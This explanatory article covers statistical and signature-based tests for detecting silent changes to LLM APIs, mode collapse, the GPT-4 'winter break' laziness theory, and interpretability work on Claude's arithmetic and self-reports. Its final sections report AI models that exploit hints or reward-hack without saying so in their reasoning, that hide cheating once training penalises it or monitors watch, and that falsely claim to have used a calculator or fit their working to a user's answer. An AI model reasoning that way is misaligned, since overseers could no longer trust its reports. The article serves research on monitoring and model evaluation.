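The averages differ by 0.04 and 0.03, so S = 0.035. To find out whether noise alone could explain this, the researcher shuffles the days. If nothing changed, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and any other division of the eight responses into two groups of four was just as likely. There are 70 such divisions. Only two of them give an S of at least 0.035, the real one and the same one with the days swapped. The p-value is therefore

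p = 2/70 ≈ 0.029

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher concludes that the distribution changed.

With one response from each day, there would be only two ways to divide the responses, both would give the same S, and p would always be 1. A pair of screenshots from before and after a suspected change has the same weakness. Chauvin and colleagues used ten responses from each side in their experiments.

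Frequent testing requires a stricter threshold. Someone who tested an unchanged model every hour at the 0.05 level would get about 440 false alarms a year. Shuffling also assumes that the noise is the same in both periods. Batch size slightly affects logprobs, so comparing a quiet night with a busy afternoon could give a small p-value even if the provider had changed nothing.

To measure how sensitive the method is, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models. They fine-tuned some for a single step, and removed some of the weights or added random noise in others. They compared logprob tracking with a test on generated text and with repeated runs of 100 algebra questions. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

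| Method | Score | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Generated text | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The costs are at GPT-4.1's prices. All three methods had trouble with LoRA fine-tuning.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across the 14 endpoints run by Fireworks and 11 across the 71 run by Chutes. They did not try to identify the causes. New weights, compression, a different hidden prompt and new graphics processors can all shift the logprobs, so the test can detect a change in the service without establishing that the model changed.

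### Tests that use only text

Most leading models no longer return logprobs, so outsiders usually have to compare text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this purpose. It measures how often two completions have the same token in the same position. Call this similarity k, and let x and x′ be independent completions from one API and y and y′ from another. The test statistic is

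MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average over many completions. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose the answers are single tokens, and one API answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, while the other answers "yes" 60% of the time. Two answers from the first API match with probability 0.68, two from the second with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. That gives 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. Shuffling the answers then gives a p-value, as before.

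Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution from the weights Meta released. This is stronger evidence than a user's impression because the published weights provide a reference. But it doesn't show that 11 providers were cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the distance between two copies of the same model could be quite large even with a reputable provider.

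Cai and colleagues also found that text-only tests often miss compression. They trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per model version to distinguish the text of four open models from that of copies compressed to 8 bits. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. Earlier work had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When asked directly about their size or compression, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

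For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Gao's test detected compression less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is its false-alarm rate. It worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but a provider could defeat it by mixing answers from the original and compressed models. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model, the test did no better than chance.

If a trained classifier can't recognise 8-bit compression in ordinary chat, users who blamed it for worse responses in 2025 were probably guessing. But heavier compression might be easier to notice, and Cai and colleagues didn't test long coding sessions.

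### Borderline prompts

A researcher can make text-based tests much more sensitive to model changes by choosing the right prompts. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a method that uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. A program tries thousands of short prompts at a low temperature and keeps those that don't always get the same first token. It later repeats these prompts and compares the new answers with the old ones.

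If two tokens are far more likely than any others, and the logit of the first exceeds that of the second by g, the model picks the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When two tokens are exactly tied, the probability P of choosing the first is 50% at any temperature T. Suppose an update raises the gap g between their logits from 0 to 0.03. At T = 1, P rises only to 50.7%, and a researcher would need tens of thousands of answers to notice. At T = 0.01, P rises to 95%, and a few dozen answers are enough.

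Chauvin reports that the method works on almost any API and costs a little more than logprob tracking. However, it depends on low temperatures, and recent Claude models accept only the default temperature, so a borderline prompt would be much less sensitive on them.

Both of Chauvin's methods found changes that providers hadn't disclosed. The text method also detected a change that the provider Together AI had announced. In January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A customer who missed the announcement would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

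### Output signatures

Two-sample tests compare distributions, whereas a signature can link a single output to particular weights, because the last layers of a network restrict which outputs are possible. One restriction is the image described earlier, the d-dimensional space that contains all of a model's logits. Finlayson and colleagues use another, which comes from normalisation.

Take an invented model with width 2. Normalisation gives every hidden state a length of 1, so the states lie on a circle and have the form (cos θ, sin θ). Suppose the learned rescaling then doubles the first number, and that "red" has the row (1, 0) in the output layer, "blue" (0, 1) and "green" (1, 1). Every output then obeys two rules:

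green = red + blue

(red / 2)² + blue² = 1

The first rule defines the image, and the second defines an ellipse inside it. Logits of 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0 for "red", "blue" and "green" satisfy both rules. Logits of 1.2, 0.6 and 1.8 satisfy the first but give 0.72 instead of 1 in the second, so this model can't have produced them. For a real model, the ellipse has thousands of dimensions. The checker reverses the output layer and the rescaling, then tests whether the result has a length of 1.

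Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from four open models and from an earlier training stage of one of them, Olmo 2. They first adjusted each output to fit the image of the model they were checking it against, so only the ellipse could reveal a mismatch. Each output was always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

An outsider can copy the image of a model fairly cheaply, as the 2024 attacks on OpenAI's models showed. Copying the ellipse is much harder because the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Researchers have copied the ellipse of a model with a width of 64, but the same calculation would take about 70 billion times as long at a width of 4,096. They know of no way to fake a matching output without copying the ellipse, but they haven't proved that none exists.

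The ranking of tokens by probability can serve as a signature even if the API hides the probabilities themselves. In a model with width 1, each token has one number in the output layer, and the hidden state multiplies all these numbers by the same amount. The model can therefore rank its tokens in only two ways, from the largest number to the smallest or the reverse. Wider models can produce more rankings, but still far fewer than are mathematically possible. For example, a random output layer with seven tokens and width 3 allowed 352 of the 5,040 possible rankings.

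Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, collected 100 complete rankings from a small Pythia model and tested whether the model could still produce them after a single training step. The step changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, but the updated model could not produce any of the 100 rankings. They also proved that finding an output layer that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. This proof concerns fake weights, and whether someone could fake a single ranking remains an open question.

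A ranking has to be long to identify a model. Distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its own fine-tuned version took the top 2,481 tokens of one ranking. The ellipse test needs logprobs for at least as many tokens as the model's width, and both tests require access to the model's output layer. A customer who gets 20 logprobs from a closed model can't use either test. The ellipse paper suggests that providers share the ellipse with a trusted third party, who could then verify outputs.

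If a set of weights can't produce a ranking, the ranking must have come from a different source. For example, a few long rankings from a closed model's API could expose a fake leak of its weights. Finlayson and colleagues overstate the test when they say that matching rankings would prove the leaker had the true weights. The test uses only the output layer, so a leaker could combine the true output layer with invented layers below it and still pass.

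The ellipse has the same limitation, since it depends only on the output layer and the normalisation before it. A provider could compress or retrain all the layers below without changing the ellipse. Neither signature depends on the prompt, so a match also doesn't show that the model was answering the customer's question.

### Changed behaviour and changed capability

Proof that a model has changed does not show that it got worse. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes after release, and according to The Decoder, many people attributed the complaints to rising expectations.

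That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI offered separately. They asked each version whether certain numbers were prime, and all of the numbers were. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite numbers too and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". A model that always gives the same answer would score 100% or 0% on a test containing only primes, whether or not it can recognise one.

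Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. This is a real change for anyone who relies on that instruction, but it doesn't show that the June version would fail if a different prompt got it to write out the steps.

Their programming test had a similar problem. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around code that could have been as good as before.

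To show that a capability has declined, a researcher has to test both versions in ways that would reveal it, for instance by removing the formatting marks or trying several prompts. In Claude Code, users could restore high effort with a command, so the lower default in March 2026 changed the model's usual behavior more than its capabilities. How a test counts refusals can have an even larger effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, but 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong.

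## Mode collapse and the winter-break theory of lazy answers

Like the users' theories about Claude's decline, two earlier theories about OpenAI's models were guesses about a hidden cause, based on outputs. In November 2022, a widely read post attributed a model's repetitive answers to a training method that OpenAI hadn't used for that model. A year later, users suggested that GPT-4 was writing less because it had learned that people slow down in December.

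### A model that kept choosing 97

The first theory appeared on the forum LessWrong in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as janus. The post compared two OpenAI models. One was davinci, a base model, which means that it had only learned to predict text. The other was text-davinci-002, which had also gone through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. By "mode collapse" janus meant a drastic bias towards particular answers, and gave several examples:

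- When janus asked "are bugs real?" at a temperature of 1, text-davinci-002 replied almost identically every time that there was no one answer. It often gave its next token a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied widely.
- Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97.
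- In a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, text-davinci-002 kept making the lawyer leave soon after the start.
- When janus rewrote part of an answer, the model adapted to the change for a while and then usually returned to nearly the same ending.

A lower temperature would also make answers more alike, so janus tried raising it. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. To see how this can happen, suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.9%, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1%. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. The top token then has a probability of 9%, the sensible alternatives together have 3%, and the nonsensical tokens together have 89%.

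Changing the temperature also never changes how a model ranks tokens, but davinci and text-davinci-002 ranked the numbers differently. Davinci was probably not the model OpenAI had started from, but janus found that the likelier candidate, code-davinci-002, had preferences similar to davinci's. The outputs were therefore good evidence that text-davinci-002 was not just its base model sampled at a lower temperature.

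They were much weaker evidence about how OpenAI had trained it. The post's original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model is trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Base training penalises unjustified confidence, while reinforcement learning can reward a model for always giving the highest-scoring answer. RLHF was therefore a plausible cause, and janus assumed that OpenAI had used it.

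### The correction

Several credible sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A note on OpenAI's website mentioned a "similar but slightly different" method that used the same human feedback data. In its model index, OpenAI called this method FeedME, a kind of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. People wrote some of the examples, and models wrote others that human raters scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* draws the same distinction and describes the next model, text-davinci-003, as a true RLHF model.

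On 19 November 2022, eleven days after the original post, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. janus also retitled the original post, added a correction at the top and apologised for spreading the error, but left the rest of the text as it was. Only the claim about training was wrong, and the observations still held. For months janus had described the behaviour to dozens of people as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected.

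OpenAI's documentation made this mistake easy to make. In a later forum thread, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF*, one participant accused the company of lying or at least badly misleading readers for ten months of 2022. Another replied that the documentation was easy to misread but that OpenAI hadn't explicitly lied.

RLHF may still have played an indirect part. According to a comment on the update, OpenAI's Jan Leike said that the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. If RLHF had narrowed one of those earlier models, text-davinci-002 could have learned the narrowness by imitation. Leike's answer didn't specify how OpenAI had trained them. At least four causes therefore fit the same outputs:

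| Possible cause | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The same model just before and just after that step |
| Fine-tuning on uniform examples | Copies of one base model, fine-tuned on uniform or varied examples |
| Imitation of a model narrowed by RLHF | Copies of one base model, fine-tuned on samples from models with and without RLHF |
| The question-and-answer format of the prompt | The same weights, with and without the format |

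In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compared the base model code-davinci-002 with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI had trained only text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and that model didn't show the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's probabilities weren't consistently more spread out than the other two models'. Even davinci made the lawyer leave in six of ten continuations, though at a temperature of only 0.3.

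A commenter objected that the probabilities of single tokens can miss mode collapse. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a model that his team had accidentally trained too hard to write positive text. It ended every story with a wedding party. Such a model might word each sentence in many ways and still always reach the same ending. The commenter suggested measuring how much whole answers differ in meaning, and found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than text-davinci-002's.

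### Comparisons between training stages

Researchers have since made such measurements on models whose developers publish the weights after every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between answers. The table shows how much diversity remained after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

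| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | 93% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The Think line was fine-tuned on worked solutions by only two other models, which narrowed its outputs. Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned model, not from the base, and used examples from a broader range of sources, so the same method raised diversity from 38% to 62%.

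These results make FeedME a plausible cause of text-davinci-002's behaviour, since imitating a narrow set of answers was enough to remove most of the diversity in Olmo 3. They don't rule out RLHF as a cause, because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses rewards that a program can verify, such as whether an answer is correct, and human ratings may have a different effect. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced diversity. In 2025, Peeperkorn and colleagues had already found the largest losses at DPO for stories, while Dang and colleagues had found them at supervised fine-tuning for reasoning tasks.

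The Olmo results also support the commenter's objection. On a set of story prompts, the Think line's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of the narrowing on other tasks was useful because it removed wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

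Studies like this can support a causal claim because they compare a model immediately before and after one stage, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Any difference larger than the sampling noise must come from that stage. Samples from a finished model show only the combined effect of all the stages. The finished Think and Instruct models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, so an API user would find them about equally repetitive and couldn't tell that DPO had removed 4 percentage points in one line and 23 in the other. When janus compared davinci with text-davinci-002, any difference could have come from anything OpenAI had done between the two models.

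But each stage combines a method with a set of training data, and Think and Instruct differ in more than the number of sources. To isolate the method, researchers would have to apply two methods to the same data. The prompt format can also affect the comparison. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) compares four stages of OLMo 2, with bare prompts for the base model and a chat format for the later versions. Chat formats can reduce diversity by themselves, so a difference between the base model and the next stage could come from the training, the format or both. Karouzos and colleagues tested one effect of format by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, but diversity didn't recover.

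### Shorter answers in December

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. It gave short answers, explained how to do a task instead of doing it, or refused. Some people proposed that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December, and that the date in its hidden instructions gave it the month.

On 11 December, the developer Rob Lynch published a test of this idea. He gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through the API under two system prompts, one that gave the month as May and one that gave it as December, and collected 477 answers for each. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷.

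These figures imply that the lengths of individual answers had a standard deviation of about 630 characters. If the lengths roughly followed a bell curve, a random May answer would have been longer than a random December answer about 59% of the time.

Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the lengths didn't follow a bell curve. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports that Arawjo used a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive reports that other users had trouble reproducing the result, but TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports an independent replication.

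Arawjo's objection to the t-test isn't decisive, because averages of 477 answers are approximately normally distributed even when individual lengths are fairly skewed. A failed replication isn't decisive either if its sample is too small. With the variation in Lynch's data, a researcher would need about 140 answers for each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference.

The larger problem is that Lynch used only one task and one pair of system prompts. Asking the same question 477 times compares those two prompts precisely, but it provides no information about other December dates or other tasks. If the difference was real, changing the month caused it, since nothing else in the request changed, but that doesn't show that the model had learned anything about winter.

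### What OpenAI said

OpenAI replied through ChatGPT's account on X that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November and that the change wasn't intentional. It added that "training chat models is not a clean industrial process" and that separate training runs on the same data could produce noticeably different models. According to CIO Dive, the company also said a change might affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to detect.

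In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* announced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Neither announcement gave a cause for the laziness.

The 11 November update is a possible cause, since many of the complaints came soon after it. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that shorter answers saved OpenAI money, which would give the company a motive to shorten them but isn't evidence that it did. A 5% difference in length would poorly explain refusals.

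### Any two dates can give different answers

Later experiments with dates make Lynch's result less surprising. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six open models, with sampling turned off so that the same prompt always gave the same answer. Switching from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Some answers got longer and others shorter, so the changes would partly cancel over many tasks, but Lynch used only one. The month strongly influenced the Llama models, while the year mattered more for two others. In one Llama model, January dates changed the output five times as much as a typical date did.

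In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, looking for a pattern across 2024. Accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points between the best and worst dates. The median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02, so scores did not generally rise or fall over the year.

That correlation could miss a dip confined to December. A more useful measurement is how often two models scored on the same side of their yearly averages on a given date. They did so 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If every model scored below its average on every December date and the other dates were random, the figure would be about 54%. This counts against a strong December effect common to all the models, but GPT-4 could still have had one of its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured accuracy,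 not the length of answers.

A better test of the winter-break theory would use one fixed version of GPT-4, hundreds of different tasks and many dates in every month. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A learned December slowdown | Shorter answers on most December dates and most tasks |
| Sensitivity to any change in the prompt | Differences between many pairs of dates, in directions that depend on the task |
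| The November update | Shorter answers than the previous version gives, whatever the date |
| Chance | No difference in new samples |

More than one of these could be true. Even a consistent December effect wouldn't show what the model had learned. Matei Zaharia, one of the researchers who had compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, told CIO Dive that the training text from December might have been less detailed, though he thought the difference was small enough to be chance. A model could learn to write less after the word "December" without any connection to people taking time off. To test this, a researcher could leave out the date and mention an approaching holiday in another month. If the answers still became shorter, the word "December" couldn't be the whole explanation.

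## Claude's explanation of how it adds two numbers

A user can also ask a model how it arrived at an answer. The reply is a self-report, a statement by a model about its own states or workings. A self-report can be true by luck, for instance if the model repeats a standard explanation that happens to fit. It is grounded only if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Telling a grounded report from a lucky one usually takes evidence from inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) obtained such evidence by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They also asked the model how it had done the sum.

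### Two pathways for 36 + 59

Claude gave the right answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had added the numbers, it described the method children learn at school. But in the circuit they found, one pathway worked out the last digit of the sum while another estimated its size.

| Step | Claude's explanation | The circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so the answer ends in 5 | "Ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5" |
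| Carry | 1 | None found |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | "Near 36" and "near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92" |
| Result | 95 | 95, which ends in 5 and is near 92 |

The phrases in the last column are the researchers' approximate labels, so 36 and 60 need not add up to 92. The estimate doesn't have to be exact either, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any estimate between 90 and 100. The network can therefore get the tens digit right without computing a carry.

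Claude's explanation wasn't entirely wrong, since both methods get the last digit from 6 and 9. The circuit does this with what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explain why the network needs this intermediate step. The input to a feature is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Call this total f(a, b). Then

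f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature recognised sums of 5 in one step, and so had a positive input for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no explicit sum. In one example, Claude had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, the correct year. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the feature to add.

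### How the researchers traced the circuit

The units in a feed-forward layer are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a substitute for these layers, made of 30 million features that ideally each respond to one recognisable thing. Only about a hundred are active for a given token. For each prompt, the researchers copied the attention weights and normalisation factors from the real model and added error terms to make up for whatever the substitute got wrong. Within that one prompt, the input to each feature t is then a simple sum over everything that feeds into it:

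hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. The resulting graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A program removed the less important parts. This pruning typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers labelled and grouped the remaining features by hand. They plotted each addition feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

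The graph describes the substitute model, which can match Claude's output on a prompt but compute it differently. To check for this, the researchers reversed the sign of a group of features in Claude itself and recorded what changed. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers.

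Neither answer is evidence against carrying, because a person who carries the 1 but misreads a digit could also get 98, from 39 + 59, or 91, from 36 + 55. The intermediate features provide better evidence. Suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact, but it should have fallen if the size of the answer had depended on a carry from 6 + 9.

The method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, and no one can interpret the error terms that correct the substitute model. Without those corrections, the best substitute for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases,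 they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

Despite these limits, interventions on the two pathways changed Claude's answers, which is good evidence that it uses them. It is less certain that Claude does no carrying at all, since a carry could be in the part of the computation that the graph misses. The pathways may also not be the only good description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes addition in three mid-sized models as a version of the Clock algorithm.

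### Where the explanation came from

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying the 1. It learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights until the answers came out right, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

A model that did carry the 1 would probably have given the same explanation, so the explanation is very weak evidence about which of the two circuits Claude uses. A user who believed it would be relying on an assumption about how computers add. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found the same features, which ruled out that Claude had used a different method there.

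Claude's wrong answers would be more informative than its explanations. Forgetting a carry always makes the result 10 too low, whereas a poor estimate of size can make it 10 too low or 10 too high. If many answers were 10 too high, forgotten carries would be an unlikely explanation. But there are few errors to study if a model rarely gets two-digit sums wrong, and Anthropic's API doesn't return logprobs, which would show how much probability the model gave to wrong answers.

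One example can't show that all self-reports are ungrounded. Attention gives a model access to hidden states from the addition while it writes its explanation, so it could in principle use them. Claude may also have been justifying its answer rather than trying to describe its own processing, since people who ask "how did you get that?" often want a justification.

### Reasoning written before the answer

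Claude wrote its explanation after answering. Reasoning models write out steps before answering, and these steps can influence the answer because the model reads them as it continues. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of such reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the first case, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and the circuit did compute the square root of 64. In the second case, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation.

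In the third, Claude again had to find this cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Inside the network, Claude divided 4 by 5, and it presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true value in radians is about 0.755. A reader would see Claude multiply 0.8 by 5 to get 4, but would not see that it had derived the 0.8 from the user's answer.

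The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features involved. They also changed the user's suggested answer, a test that API users can run because it needs no access to the network. In the cosine problem, Claude's reasoning always ended at the answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, it still got 8 for the square root of 64. The test shows that the suggestion affected the answer, but not how.

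Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues used this approach in a larger study, which Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. The researchers selected cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

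Some answers would have changed even without the hint, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose a question has four options, 30% of answers switch to the hinted one, and 4% switch to one of the other two, an average of 2% each. Chance then accounts for about 2 of the 30 percentage points, and the hint for the other 28.

On average, Claude acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. With the message about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity can't explain the omissions.

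Chen and colleagues also tried to raise the rate by training Claude on hard maths and coding problems, where reasoning should help. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, they trained models in six settings that rewarded choosing the wrong answer a hint pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

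### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

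During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop would then have come from the model using fewer such words per hack, not from mentioning fewer hacks.

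In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. An API user who saw only the finished model could not have worked this out, because a model that doesn't hack could also produce reasoning that never mentions hacking.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model did in October 2026, and that nobody knew this when Gemini was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

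### When the reasoning is informative

Written reasoning can still be useful. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, used one language model to read the reasoning of another and look for reward hacking in programming tasks. GPT-4o could do this for a stronger model. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) gives the results for one trick, quitting the tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of cases, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. When the researchers added such a monitor to training, however, the model still cheated but stopped mentioning it, an outcome similar to that of Google's accident.

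Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitors of this kind miss some misbehaviour. They recommend using these monitors alongside other safety methods, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect what the reasoning reveals.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, objected to the conclusions people had drawn from Chen's experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It pointed out that the hints were very easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, but it has to write down intermediate results and read them back when a task takes more consecutive steps than its layers allow. METR repeated the experiment with hints that took some working out. When a hint was too complicated to use without written steps, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model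 had used it.

This is a strong argument, but it depends on what a model can do without writing. That changes as models improve, and may also change with their design. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* quoted a TechCrunch article on reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". This generally means passing hidden states through some of the same layers several times before producing a token. Such a model can carry out more steps without writing any text.

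A mention of a shortcut is therefore much better evidence than silence. Suppose a model uses a hint on half of all questions, acknowledges it 25% of the time when it does, and never mentions a hint it hasn't used. Any mention then proves that the model used the hint, while silence lowers the probability that it did only from 50% to 43%. If the hint were so complicated that the model acknowledged it 99% of the times it used it, silence would lower the probability to 1%.

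A researcher can test whether a written step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. This is possible with open models, but rarely through an API. According to Google Cloud, requests at Gemini's minimal thinking level fail if they lack a "thought signature", an encrypted record of earlier reasoning that users can send back but not rewrite. OpenAI and Anthropic return only a summary of the reasoning for their leading models. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, the model may not have used it, may have used it without mentioning it, or may have mentioned it in a sentence that the summary left out.

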